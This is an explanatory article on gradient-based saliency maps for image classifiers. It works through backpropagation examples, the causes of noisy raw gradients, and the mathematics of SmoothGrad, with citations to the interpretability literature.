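# Smoothing gradient-based explanations of neurons in image classifiers

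## What does it mean to trace a neuron back to the pixels?

Gradient-based explanation shows which pixels of an image affect a particular number inside an image classifier. A classifier takes the pixel values of an image and returns a number for each class it has learned, such as "gazelle" or "ostrich". To explain one of these numbers, a researcher starts at the unit that produced it and sends a signal back through the network to get a value for every pixel, which is the rate at which the number would change if that pixel changed. People want these explanations because a classifier can give right answers for poor reasons. For example, *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari, 2021) describes a network that told wolves from huskies by the snow around them.

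These explanations are post-hoc, meaning that they are applied to a trained classifier without changing it. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń, 2025) uses standard pretrained models without retraining them or altering their forward computation. The alternative is to design the network to be interpretable. The architecture of B-cos networks, for example, encourages the effective weights for an image to align with that image.

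### From pixels to a score

A neuron is a unit of the network that multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, then sums the products and a constant called the bias. This sum is the neuron's pre-activation, which a nonlinearity turns into the neuron's output. Convolutional classifiers usually use the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The ReLU can be written as a multiplication, output = gate × pre-activation, where the gate is 1 if the pre-activation is positive and 0 otherwise.

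Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the outputs of the previous layer as its input. In a convolutional layer, each neuron receives only a small patch of the previous layer, and neurons at different positions share the same weights. Max-pooling layers shrink the grid of outputs by keeping only the largest value in each small block. The last layer has one neuron per class, whose output is the score of that class. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities. Explanations usually start from the score, also called the logit, because the probability of a class can rise just from the scores of other classes falling (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013, *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*).

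### The linear case

Suppose the network had no gates at all. The score would then be a single weighted sum of the pixels,

s = w·x + b,

where x lists the pixel values, w holds one weight per pixel and b is a constant. Here the weight vector is the whole explanation. It gives the effect of every pixel, it is the same for every image, and one can display it as a picture, since it has exactly as many entries as the image.

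However, the weight vector can describe a model's computation correctly without looking like the thing the model detects. *Learning how to explain neural networks* (Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues, 2017) shows this with two-pixel images. Each image is the sum of a signal, y·(1, 0), and a distractor, ε·(1, 1), which adds the same random amount to both pixels. The model has to recover y, and the weights that do so are (1, −1). For example, if y = 0.5 and ε = 2, the image is (2.5, 2), and 2.5 − 2 = 0.5. The second pixel contains no signal, but its weight is as large in magnitude as the first pixel's because subtracting it cancels the distractor. Kindermans and colleagues then found that in VGG16, a standard convolutional network, a direction learned from data captured more of the information in a neuron's input than the neuron's own weights did. They conclude that weights in real networks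 also serve largely to cancel distractors.

### One backward pass by hand

Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training, extends the weight vector to networks with gates. A layer can be written as a matrix W whose rows hold the weights of its neurons. In the forward direction, the layer multiplies its input by W. The backward pass goes through the layers in reverse, multiplying the signal on each layer's neurons by the transpose of W (the same matrix with rows and columns swapped), so every connection carries the signal in reverse with its weight unchanged. A ReLU passes the signal where its gate is 1 and blocks it where the gate is 0. A max-pooling layer passes the signal only to the position that held the largest value. Ayyar and colleagues point out that in training the backward pass stops before the image, because training does not change the pixels, but an explanation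 needs the extra step to the pixels.

In this example, the input is an image of three pixels, x = (3, 1, 2), and the network has three hidden neurons, A, B and C, and one output neuron with a bias of 1.

| Hidden neuron | Weights on the pixels | Bias | Pre-activation | Gate | Output | Weight to the output neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, −1, 0) | 0 | 3 − 1 = 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| B | (0, 1, −1) | 0.5 | 1 − 2 + 0.5 = −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
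| C | (1, 0, 1) | −1 | 3 + 2 − 1 = 4 | 1 | 4 | −1 |

The score is 2·2 + 3·0 − 1·4 + 1 = 1.

The backward pass starts with a signal of 1 on the output neuron. The output weights turn it into (2, 3, −1) on the hidden neurons, and the gates turn that into (2, 0, −1) because B's gate is closed. The transposed first layer then distributes the signal over the pixels. Pixel 1 receives 2 from A and −1 from C, for a total of 1. Pixel 2 receives −2 from A, and pixel 3 receives −1 from C. The gradient of the score is therefore g = (1, −2, −1). *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) describes the same calculation as a sum over paths from a pixel to the neuron. Each path contributes the product of its weights and of the slopes of the nonlinearities along it. For a ReLU these slopes are the gates, so one closed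 gate removes the path's entire contribution.

### Gradient times input, plus a bias term

As long as A and C stay open and B stays closed, the little network is just the linear function

s = x₁ − 2x₂ − x₃ + 2.

The constant 2 collects the biases that get through the gates: 1 from C (its bias of −1 times its output weight of −1) and 1 from the output neuron. The same holds for any ReLU network. Its gates divide the space of images into regions, and inside each region

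s(x) = g·x + β,

where g is the gradient and β the bias term. Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018), in *Mad Max*, derive the formula for networks of convolutions, ReLUs and max pooling, with or without skip connections. In their account g is a long product of weight, gate and pooling matrices, and they describe it as a template that the network assembles for the image at hand and compares with it by an inner product. Simonyan and colleagues had introduced the gradient as a first-order approximation to the score near one image. For a ReLU network the approximation is exact until a gate or a pooling winner changes.

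Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, prove that the score of a network without biases equals the gradient times the input, because multiplying the input by a positive number k multiplies the score by k. They also prove that if the network has biases, the score equals that product plus, for each bias, its value times the derivative of the score with respect to it.

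In a linear model β is one fixed number, but in a network it varies with the image, because the gates determine which biases count. In the worked example, gradient times input is 3 − 2 − 2 = −1 and β is 2, so the score is positive only because of the biases. Srinivas and Fleuret take another example from earlier work, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). At x = 2 the output is 1 and the gradient is 0, so the whole output comes from β. They also count as biases the constants added by batch normalisation, a layer that recentres and rescales values with averages stored during training. In practical networks they found these constants were often much larger than the explicit biases. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, cites an experiment in which a model reduced to its bias term still classified more than 30% of the CIFAR-100 test images correctly, whereas guessing among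 the 100 classes would give about 1%.

A linear function of D pixels has D + 1 parameters, D weights and the constant β, so a map with only one value per pixel has no entry left for β. Srinivas and Fleuret use this to show that, for piecewise-linear functions in general, no saliency map can both stay the same throughout a linear region and let one recover the score from the map and the image. The gradient is constant within each region, but one generally also needs β to recover the score.

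The gradient also applies only within its region. If the second pixel in the example rises from 1 to 2, the gate of B opens once the pixel passes 1.5, and the gradient jumps to (1, 1, −4). Brightening the second pixel now raises the score, whereas before it lowered it. A real classifier has a great many such gates, which is partly why its raw gradients look like noise.

For ReLU and max pooling, differentiating the score gives the same result as holding the gates fixed and reading off the linear map. Satkiewicz and colleagues stress that the results differ for smoother nonlinearities such as GELU and for the attention layers of transformers, where the gradient also includes the change in the gate.

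### Heatmap, direction and altered image

The values from a backward pass can be used to make quite different pictures, and people discussing "the explanation" often switch between them without saying so.

A heatmap ranks pixels by importance. The classic version is the saliency map, which shows the strength of the signal that reaches each pixel. Simonyan and colleagues compute it by taking the absolute value of the gradient and, in a colour image, keeping the largest value across the colour channels. In the worked example, if the three pixels are grey, the map is (1, 2, 1). Ancona and colleagues reject absolute values because, without the signs, the map no longer separates evidence for the class from evidence against it. Other heatmaps multiply the gradient by the pixel values, which gives (3, −2, −2) and moves the top rank from the second pixel to the first. The two rankings do not contradict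 each other, because the gradient describes the effect of a tiny change to the image, while the product describes what a pixel contributes compared with a baseline, here a pixel value of zero. Ancona and colleagues call the gradient a local attribution and the product a global attribution.

The gradient, with its signs and colour channels kept, is a direction in image space. It specifies a change to the image, which in the example is to brighten the first pixel a little, darken the second twice as much, and darken the third a little. Because the gradient has negative entries, it is not an ordinary image and has to be shifted and rescaled for display.

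Adding some of that direction to the original image produces an altered image. Adding a tenth of g gives (3.1, 0.8, 1.9). The squared length of g is 6 and no gate changes, so the score rises by 0.1 times 6, from 1 to 1.6. One can feed this image to the classifier again, or repeat the step.

The distinction matters when judging how good a picture looks. An altered image consists mostly of the original photograph, so a sharp outline in it may come entirely from the photograph and not from the network. Gradient times input has a weaker form of this problem. Ancona and colleagues note that the multiplication often makes maps sharper, and that it remains unclear how much of the sharpness comes from the image. Only the bare direction avoids this problem.

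### Class outputs and hidden neurons

The backward pass can start at any neuron, not only a class output, and the early work started at hidden neurons. In *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) studied what these neurons represented in networks trained without labels on handwritten digits and on small patches of natural photographs. For a given neuron, they followed the gradient to an input of fixed norm that maximises its pre-activation, a method they named activation maximisation. For a first-layer neuron, this input is proportional to the neuron's weight vector, as in the linear case. For a second-layer neuron, they wrote the gradient as the neuron's weights, times a diagonal matrix for the nonlinearity, times the first layer's weights. Their neurons used a sigmoid, so the diagonal entries were slopes between 0 and 1/4, where a ReLU network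 has zeros and ones.

Simonyan and colleagues applied the approach to the class scores of a convolutional network trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They generated an image for each class by maximising its score. They also introduced the saliency map, which is specific to one photograph and takes a single backward pass, and credited Baehrens and colleagues with a similar earlier technique. They expected the pixels to which the score was most sensitive to lie on the object, and they used the maps to draw boxes around objects in a public competition. Their error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, which was trained with supervision for localisation, unlike their network. The maps therefore contained information about where objects were, but the error rate does not measure the maps alone, because a colour-based segmentation step extended the highlighted area to the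 rest of the object.

A reader can at least check whether the map for the class "ostrich" highlights the ostrich, but a hidden neuron has no label to check its map against. The neuron may also respond to evidence against the class. In the worked example, the third pixel raises neuron C, and C lowers the class score, so the pixel is positive in an explanation of C and negative in an explanation of the class.

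Neuron B is off, and its output stays at zero under any small change to the image, so the gradient of its output is zero at every pixel and the map is blank. The gradient of its pre-activation is (0, 1, −1), which means that raising the second pixel or lowering the third would bring the neuron closer to switching on. The pre-activation is therefore the more useful starting point for hidden ReLU neurons. The mathematics covers these neurons, but there is less experimental evidence about them. Satkiewicz and colleagues compare explanations of class scores on 1,000 photographs and leave hidden neurons to future work.

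## Why do raw gradients look like noise?

The raw saliency map of a photograph is usually a scatter of bright and dark pixels in which the object is hard to make out. The backward pass computes the exact slope of the score at that image, so the noise must come from the network or from describing the network by its slope at a single point.

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, list three earlier explanations for the noise. The first is that the gradient jumps whenever a gate switches or max pooling selects a different input. The second is saturation. The score levels off once the evidence for a class is strong, so important pixels get a small gradient. Saturation could explain why a map leaves out parts of the object, but not why it highlights an empty background. The third is that the scattered pixels actually matter to the network. Kim and colleagues complain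 that people had built new methods on these explanations without testing them rigorously.

### Gates that flip between neighbouring images

Satkiewicz and colleagues illustrate the effect of hard gates with a network of two hidden neurons,

s = ReLU(w₁·x) − ReLU(w₂·x),

where w₂ is a copy of w₁ with some of its entries set to zero. Suppose the images have four pixels, with w₁ = (1, −1, 1, 1) and w₂ = (1, −1, 0, 0). Here are two images that differ only in the first pixel:

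| Image | w₁·x | w₂·x | Score | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.51, 0.50, 0.80, 0.60) | 1.41 | 0.01 | 1.40 | (0, 0, 1, 1) |
| (0.49, 0.50, 0.80, 0.60) | 1.39 | −0.01 | 1.39 | (1, −1, 1, 1) |

If 0 is black and 1 is white, the difference is about five of the 256 grey levels in an ordinary image file. The score barely changes, but half of the map goes from zero to nonzero. In the first image, the second neuron cancels the first neuron's weights on the first two pixels. In the second image, its gate is closed, so it no longer cancels them. Each gradient is correct for its own image but not for images a very short distance away.

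This example shows only that hard gates can produce such jumps, but a benchmark in the same paper gives some idea of how much they matter in trained networks. Satkiewicz and colleagues replaced the hard decisions of the ReLU and max-pooling layers in two convolutional networks, ResNet50 and VGG11, with gradual ones, in the backward pass only. They measured Max Sensitivity, which is higher the more a map changes under small changes to the image. It fell from 0.95 to 0.12 on ResNet50 and from 0.90 to 0.21 on VGG11. Hard decisions therefore seem to cause much of the instability in these two networks, but they are not the only possible cause, since the raw gradients of PVT, a transformer whose gates are already gradual, scored 1.03. Stability also does not make a map right, since a map that was identical for every image would be perfectly stable.

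### Gradients that decorrelate with depth

One flipped gate matters little in a large network unless many others flip with it. Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, studied how these flips add up over many layers. They built networks with one input, one output, random weights and 200 ReLU neurons in each hidden layer, and computed the derivative at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the derivative moves like a random walk. Each flipped gate adds or removes a single weight, so nearby inputs have similar derivatives. With 24 layers, the derivatives closely resembled white noise, in which neighbouring values are unrelated.

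The rate of decay follows from treating the gradient as a sum over open paths. When the weights are random, different paths are uncorrelated, so the correlation between the gradients at two inputs depends on how many paths are open at both. Balduzzi and colleagues assume that each input opens half of the neurons in every layer and that a quarter are open for both inputs. Of the neurons open for one input, half are then also open for the other. The proportion of shared paths halves at every layer, and after L layers

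correlation = 1/2^L.

After ten layers the correlation is about 0.001. It falls more slowly in residual networks (resnets), whose skip connections add a layer's input to its output, giving the signal a route around the gates. With batch normalisation and suitable scaling, it falls roughly as 1/√L. For a resnet of 100 layers, the theory gives a correlation of 0.7 if each layer's new contribution is scaled down to a tenth, and 0.1 if it is not.

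Balduzzi and colleagues found the same pattern in convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In two-layer networks, the correlations between gradients at different images had a visible structure. In 50-layer networks, this structure remained only in those with skip connections.

However, these results are for untrained networks, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease during training. The results also concern how gradients vary between inputs, whereas the noise in a saliency map is variation between neighbouring pixels of one image. The two could be related in a convolutional layer, where neighbouring neurons apply the same weights to slightly shifted patches, but the theorem covers only fully connected networks. The theory also does not easily explain why ResNet50's raw gradients look noisy, since its skip connections should protect it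 from shattering. In the benchmark by Satkiewicz and colleagues, its raw gradients were no more stable than those of VGG11, which has no skip connections, although this comparison is rough because the two networks also differ in depth.

### Irrelevant features that pass through the network

Kim and colleagues propose a different cause. A gate opens for any positive pre-activation, whether or not its feature helps classify the image, so the backward signal also reaches the pixels of irrelevant features, including background pixels.

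One experiment tested whether saliency maps can highlight useless pixels by covering the upper left corner of every CIFAR-10 training image with a 10 × 10 patch of random values and training a network on the result. The network's test accuracy hardly changed. The patch carried no information about the class, but the saliency maps were nonzero in that corner.

In another experiment, they marked which pixels belonged to the object in 100 correctly classified images. They then blanked out either object or background features in the intermediate layers, a few at a time, and tracked the difference between the correct class's score and the highest score of any other class. Blanking out object features reduced this difference more. When they looked at the outputs of these layers, however, background features seemed to survive about as often as object features. They left measuring how often to a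 future study.

Rectified Gradient reduces this noise by changing the backward pass. It multiplies each neuron's output by the signal arriving at that neuron, and blocks the signal unless the product exceeds a threshold. In the paper that introduced the method, the visual comparisons use the 98th percentile of each layer as the threshold, so only about 2% of the neurons pass the signal on. The resulting maps have much less background noise. But discarding weak signals at every layer produces a sparse map whether or not those signals meant anything, so the clean appearance does not confirm the explanation.

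The patch experiment is also less decisive than it looks, because a map that highlights the patch may describe the network correctly. To compare methods, Kim and colleagues put the same patch on every image. A network can use constant pixels as it uses a bias, and nothing in training penalises this. Changing the patch could then change the score, even though the patch is useless for telling a dog from a truck. Kim and colleagues also caution that their result does not mean all the noise comes from irrelevant features.

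### Max pooling and strides

Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, trace part of the noise to the layers that shrink the image. Max pooling passes the whole gradient back to the position that had the largest value, so a gradient of 4 on a 2 × 2 block becomes 4, 0, 0, 0, whereas average pooling would give 1, 1, 1, 1. Over a whole image, this leaves a checkerboard-like pattern of spikes and gaps. In Fourier terms, the gradient has strong high frequencies, meaning that its values change sharply from one pixel to the next.

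Strides have a related effect. A strided layer moves its filter by more than one pixel at a time, so it can cover some pixels more often than others. For example, a filter three pixels wide that moves two pixels at a time covers every second pixel twice and the others once.

Muzellec and colleagues measured the high frequencies in the gradient at each layer of ResNet50 and found that they increased sharply at each max-pooling step. An untrained ResNet50 showed a similar pattern, so this part of the noise does not depend on what the network has learned. Replacing max pooling with average pooling made the increase much smaller. VGG16 gave similar results, and reducing its max-pooling stride from 2 to 1 also reduced the high frequencies.

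Muzellec and colleagues then filtered the high frequencies out of the gradient. On ResNet50 this raised the faithfulness score of the plain saliency map from 0.18 to 0.28. The score is higher when the pixels that the map ranks highest have the most effect on the prediction. They had chosen the filter to maximise this score, though on different images. A second measure of fidelity did not improve (0.40 before and 0.39 after). Filtering helped less on ViT, a vision transformer, which fits their explanation because ViT has no max pooling.

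Muzellec and colleagues argue that the gradient's high frequencies carry no information. They used the gradient to predict the network's output after a change to the image, and the filtered gradient did almost as well as the full one. Replacing the gradient with zeros, shuffled values or random noise gave much worse predictions.

This test can miss a real effect, however. Suppose the gradient is g = l + h, where l is the low-frequency part that the filter keeps and h is the high-frequency part that it removes. The two parts are at right angles, so l·h = 0. For a small change ε to the image, the score changes by

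l·ε + h·ε,

and the second term is zero if ε contains none of the fine pattern in h. But if the change follows the fine pattern itself, so that ε = t·h for a small number t, the score changes by t‖h‖², while the filtered gradient predicts no change at all. The high frequencies may come from the architecture and may rarely matter for ordinary changes to a photograph, but they are a real property of the function that the network computes.

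### Dependence on patterns that people cannot see

The rival view is that the map looks like noise because the network depends on patterns that mean nothing to people. Adversarial examples, which are images with changes too small for a person to notice that make a classifier give a wrong answer, support this view. An accurate map of what such a classifier is sensitive to should show those meaningless-looking patterns.

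Adversarial training reduces this weakness. It alters the training images, within a small limit, to increase the network's error, and trains the network to classify the altered images correctly. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) compared the gradients of networks with and without this training. It plotted the gradient of the loss (the error that training minimises) instead of one class score. The gradients of ordinary networks looked very noisy, while those of adversarially trained networks followed edges and other features that people recognise.

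This result is hard to explain by architecture alone. Adversarial training changes a network's weights but not its layers, so the gradient becomes recognisable even though the ReLUs and pooling operations remain. The noise could still come from flipping gates, since robust training could produce weights for which fewer important gates flip near a typical image.

*Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) notes that other ways of making networks robust have the same effect on gradients, but cautions that claims about alignment with human vision rest mainly on pictures of what the networks have learned. Firmer claims would need a formal definition of alignment.

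Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested the relationship in the opposite direction. They trained classifiers directly to have gradients that align with human perception, and these classifiers became more robust to adversarial attacks. There would be no obvious reason for this if the noise were only a flaw in how gradients display a network. The result suggests that at least some of the noise and the adversarial weakness are the same property of the network.

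### Directions in which photographs do not vary

In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) offer an explanation for the gradients of robust networks. They assume that natural images lie on a manifold, a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space of all possible images. A small change to a natural image is on-manifold if it leads to another natural image, and off-manifold if it is at right angles to the surface. Most random speckle would be off-manifold.

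Suppose two pixels are always equal in natural images, so the manifold is the diagonal line through (0, 0) and (1, 1). If a linear model has the weights g = (3, −1), they split into an on-manifold part, (1, 1), and an off-manifold part, (2, −2). The model gives any natural image (a, a) the score 3a − a = 2a. A model with the weights (1, 1) would give the same score, so ordinary training does not favor it, even though its weights look cleaner.

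Srinivas and colleagues define how well a gradient aligns with the manifold by the proportion of its squared length that lies off it,

ρ = ‖g − Pg‖² / ‖g‖²,

where P projects a vector onto the directions along the manifold. In the example ρ = 8/10, so 80% of the squared length lies in a direction in which natural images never vary. They prove that, for very small random noise, this proportion equals another quantity, which is the average squared change in the output when one adds only the off-manifold part of the noise, divided by the average squared change when one adds all of it. The reason is that a small change u alters the output by about g·u. For noise that is equally strong in every direction, the average of (g·u)² is proportional to ‖g‖², and for its off-manifold part it is proportional to ‖g − Pg‖². A model therefore has gradients along the manifold exactly when it is relatively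 insensitive to changes off the manifold.

Common forms of robust training penalise sensitivity equally in all directions, yet they favour models that are less sensitive off the manifold. One reason that Srinivas and colleagues give is that these penalties work alongside the classification loss, which uses images on the manifold. The two-pixel model needs its on-manifold weights to classify correctly, but it can lose its off-manifold weights without increasing the classification loss. The vector (1, 1) is also the shortest weight vector that gives 2a on natural images. Srinivas and colleagues found that networks trained for robustness in several ways were less sensitive off the manifold, and that this property correlated well with perceptual alignment. They measured alignment by comparing the networks' gradients with those of generative models, which learn the distribution of images, so the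 result depends on how well these models stand in for human perception.

Srinivas and colleagues also divide each image into a signal, the pixels that carry information about the class, and a distractor, the pixels that do not. They then prove a stronger result, that the gradients of a Bayes optimal classifier, the best possible one given the true distribution of images, lie only on the signal. The proof relies on a mask that separates the two sets of pixels. In the example of Kindermans and colleagues, signal and distractor overlap in the same pixel, so even a perfect model's gradient does not look like the signal. Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that the division may be trivial for datasets with many diverse classes, because the background can then also carry information about the class. ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, may well be such a dataset.

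### Structure that does not affect the decision

Srinivas and Fleuret argue in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) that even a recognisable gradient may not show how the classifier reaches its decision. The softmax depends only on the differences between class scores, so scores of 5 and 3 give the same probabilities as scores of 105 and 103. Adding the same function q(x) to every class score therefore leaves the probabilities unchanged, but it changes the gradient of each score from ∇s to ∇s + ∇q. One could choose q to make that gradient show a clear object or only noise.

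This is a drawback of explaining the score instead of the probability. The difference between two class scores doesn't have this problem, because q cancels out. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that the structure in a score's gradient comes from the classifier's implicit model of the images themselves. On this view, a gradient could resemble a bird because the network has learned what images of birds look like, even if some of that structure doesn't help distinguish birds from other classes.

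### What smoothing could remove

These explanations are largely compatible. Max pooling adds fine patterns to the gradient even in an untrained network, flipping gates make the gradient unstable, and ordinary training leaves sensitivities that natural photographs do not reveal. All three effects are properties of the function the network computes, so what counts as noise depends on which changes to the image an explanation should cover.

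Suppose a smoothing method replaced the two-pixel model's weights (3, −1) with (1, 1). For natural images, where the two pixels are always equal, the smoothed map would still predict every change in the score correctly. It would suit someone who wants to know whether a classifier recognises huskies by the snow around them. But raising the first pixel by 0.1 and lowering the second by 0.1 increases the model's score by 0.4, while the smoothed map predicts no change. Someone checking the classifier for adversarial weaknesses would need the part of the gradient that smoothing removed.

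## What does averaging gradients over noisy inputs do?

SmoothGrad replaces the gradient at one image with the average of the gradients at many noisy copies of that image. To motivate the method, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, gradually added a small random perturbation to a photograph and plotted the derivatives of the score with respect to one pixel's red, green and blue values. The first and last images looked the same to a person, and the classifier gave the right answer at every step, but the three derivatives changed sharply, even relative to the largest entry of the whole gradient. Smilkov and colleagues concluded that the gradient at a single point is less meaningful than its average over a neighbourhood.

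### The procedure

The method adds a random number to every pixel value, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and runs an ordinary backward pass on the noisy copy. It repeats this n times with fresh noise and averages the results:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) Σ ∇s(x + εᵢ), with εᵢ ~ N(0, σ²I).

The network itself stays as it is, and the same averaging works with any other gradient-based map.

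Smilkov and colleagues tried different noise levels on ImageNet photographs, using the network Inception v3. They found that a standard deviation (σ) of 10% to 20% of the pixel range gave the best balance between a sharp map and the structure of the original image, although the ideal level varied from image to image. On the usual scale of 256 grey levels, this is about 26 to 51 levels, which a person would see as heavy grain. Averaging more than 50 samples hardly changed the maps. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still uses similar settings, with 5% to 20% noise and about 50 copies.

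The evidence in the original paper is almost entirely visual. Smilkov and colleagues inspected 200 random images and found SmoothGrad's maps consistently more coherent than raw gradients and than Integrated Gradients, a method that averages gradients along a path from a baseline image to the photograph. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative signals in the backward pass, gave the sharpest maps on some images but failed on others, especially those with a uniform background, where SmoothGrad helped most. SmoothGrad also seemed to separate the two classes better in photographs with two objects. Smilkov and colleagues acknowledged that they had no ground truth for checking these comparisons.

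Some of a map's clean look also comes from how it is displayed. Taking absolute values gave clearer pictures on ImageNet. Capping the values at about the 99th percentile helps because a few extreme pixels can otherwise leave the rest of the map almost black.

### The gradient of a blurred score

Let s_σ(x) be the average score of the noisy copies,

s_σ(x) = E[s(x + ε)].

The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so

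∇s_σ(x) = E[∇s(x + ε)].

With unlimited samples, SmoothGrad is therefore the exact gradient of a different function, s_σ. This holds even for ReLU networks, whose gradients jump, because the noise has zero probability of landing exactly on a jump. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues, 2020) describes s_σ as the convolution of the network with a Gaussian. The same operation blurs photographs, but here it averages the score over nearby images rather than mixing neighbouring pixels of the map.

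Averaging gradients over noisy inputs removes small, rapid ripples in the score. For example, a one-pixel image might have the score s(x) = x + 0.01·sin(1000x). The ripple never changes the score by more than 0.01, but it makes the gradient, 1 + 10·cos(1000x), swing between −9 and 11. Averaging over Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ multiplies a wave of frequency k by exp(−k²σ²/2). With σ = 0.005, that factor is about 0.000004 for the ripple, so the averaged gradient is almost exactly 1.

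SmoothGrad removes only the parts of the gradient that vary from one noisy copy to the next, so the blur does not change linear functions. The two-pixel model with weights (3, −1) has the same gradient at every noisy copy, so SmoothGrad returns (3, −1) at any noise scale, including the part that never shows up on natural images. For the same reason, SmoothGrad keeps the weights that cancel a distractor in the example of Kindermans and colleagues.

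The identity also requires the gradients to keep their signs when they are averaged. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of explanation methods, writes SmoothGrad with the absolute value inside the average and notes that this version is not the gradient of any smoothed model. If a pixel's gradient is 1 in half of the noisy copies and −1 in the other half, the average of the gradients is 0, but the average of their absolute values is 1. Taking the absolute value after averaging, for display, does not cause this problem.

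Averaging gradients over noisy inputs smooths them, although *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative* (Seo, Choe and colleagues, 2018) claims that SmoothGrad does not smooth the gradient. The paper expands the average as a Taylor series, which gives the raw gradient plus terms in its higher derivatives, and finds no term that corresponds to smoothing. But the first of these extra terms, σ²/2 times the sum of the gradient's second derivatives, does smooth the gradient, because it lowers peaks and raises troughs. The series also assumes that the score can be differentiated many times. Inside a linear region of a ReLU network, all the higher derivatives are zero, so the series gives back the raw gradient and misses the effect of the noise switching ReLUs on or off.

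### The average gate

For a single ReLU neuron one can work out the average exactly. Its pre-activation is z = w·x + b, and the noise adds w·ε, which is normal with standard deviation σ‖w‖. The gate is open whenever the sum is positive, so the average gate is

Φ(z / (σ‖w‖)),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than t. If the weight vector has length 1, this is simply Φ(z/σ), and SmoothGrad for the neuron is Φ(z/σ)·w.

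| z/σ | −2 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gate | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average gate | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

Averaging turns the hard step in the ReLU's gradient into a gradual one whose width is σ. The neuron's average output is a smooth curve close to softplus, a common substitute for the ReLU.

Averaging removes most of the jump in the earlier example with two hidden neurons, where the gradient changed from (0, 0, 1, 1) to (1, −1, 1, 1) between two nearly identical images. With σ = 0.1, the first neuron stays open for nearly every noisy copy, and the second neuron's average gate drops from 0.53 to 0.47 instead of from 1 to 0. The smoothed gradients for the two images are about (0.47, −0.47, 1, 1) and (0.53, −0.53, 1, 1).

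Averaging can also change which pixels matter most. In the three-pixel network from the first worked example, neuron B was off, with a pre-activation of −0.5, and the gradient was (1, −2, −1). With σ = 0.5, B opens at 24% of the noisy copies, while A and C stay open at nearly all of them. The smoothed gradient is

2·(1, −1, 0) + 3·0.24·(0, 1, −1) − (1, 0, 1) ≈ (1, −1.28, −1.72),

and the third pixel overtakes the second. The smoothed gradient includes a neuron that contributes nothing at the image itself but would contribute after a moderate change.

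Adding up the average gates like this works only in a network with a single hidden layer. In a deeper network, the noise that reaches later neurons has already passed through other gates and is no longer normally distributed, so we have to estimate the average gradient by sampling noisy inputs.

### A linear fit to the noisy scores

The average gradient also equals an average of score times noise:

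E[∇s(x + ε)] = E[s(x + ε)·ε] / σ².

This identity is Stein's lemma. For one pixel, it follows from integration by parts, which moves the derivative from the score to the density p of the noise. The slope of a normal density is −(ε/σ²)·p(ε), and its minus sign cancels the one from the integration. We can check the identity for a neuron with z = 0 and a weight of 1, using noise with σ = 1. The average of ReLU(ε)·ε is half the average of ε², or 0.5, which matches Φ(0).

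The right-hand side contains no gradient. A pixel gets a large positive value if the copies in which it is brighter tend to have higher scores. In principle, one could therefore compute SmoothGrad by running the classifier forward on noisy images, without access to its weights.

Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, use the identity to connect SmoothGrad to LIME, a method that explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to the classifier's outputs near the input. Their variant, C-LIME, fits a linear model to the scores at Gaussian-noised inputs, with no extra weighting and no penalty on complexity. It picks the v and c that minimise

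E[(s(x + ε) − v·ε − c)²].

Setting the derivative with respect to v to zero gives E[s(x + ε)·ε] = σ²v, because the noise has mean zero and is independent between pixels. So v = E[s(x + ε)·ε]/σ². This is the same expression as before, so SmoothGrad and C-LIME agree in expectation.

SmoothGrad is therefore the linear function that best predicts the score, in average squared error, over Gaussian noise of size σ. Gaussian noise is equally strong in every direction, but changes in real photographs, such as those in lighting or pose, are not, so the linear function that best predicts the score over noise may not be the best one over these changes.

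Agarwal and colleagues tested the agreement on small networks trained on tabular data with 2 to 15 features, and the two explanations nearly matched after 100 samples. An image classifier's input typically has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, and a least-squares fit without a penalty needs at least that many samples to determine its weights. A backward pass gives the derivatives for all of these values at once. So although the two methods have the same limit, the least-squares fit needs far more computation on images.

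### Sampling error

If a pixel's gradient varies between noisy copies with standard deviation d, the average over n copies has a standard error of d/√n. For a neuron with z = 0, the gate is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so d = 0.5 for the gate. Fifty copies then give an average gate of 0.5 with a typical error of 0.07, and halving that error to 0.035 takes 200 copies. Agarwal and colleagues prove a bound for the whole map that scales in the same way, with the number of samples needed growing with the inverse square of the permitted error.

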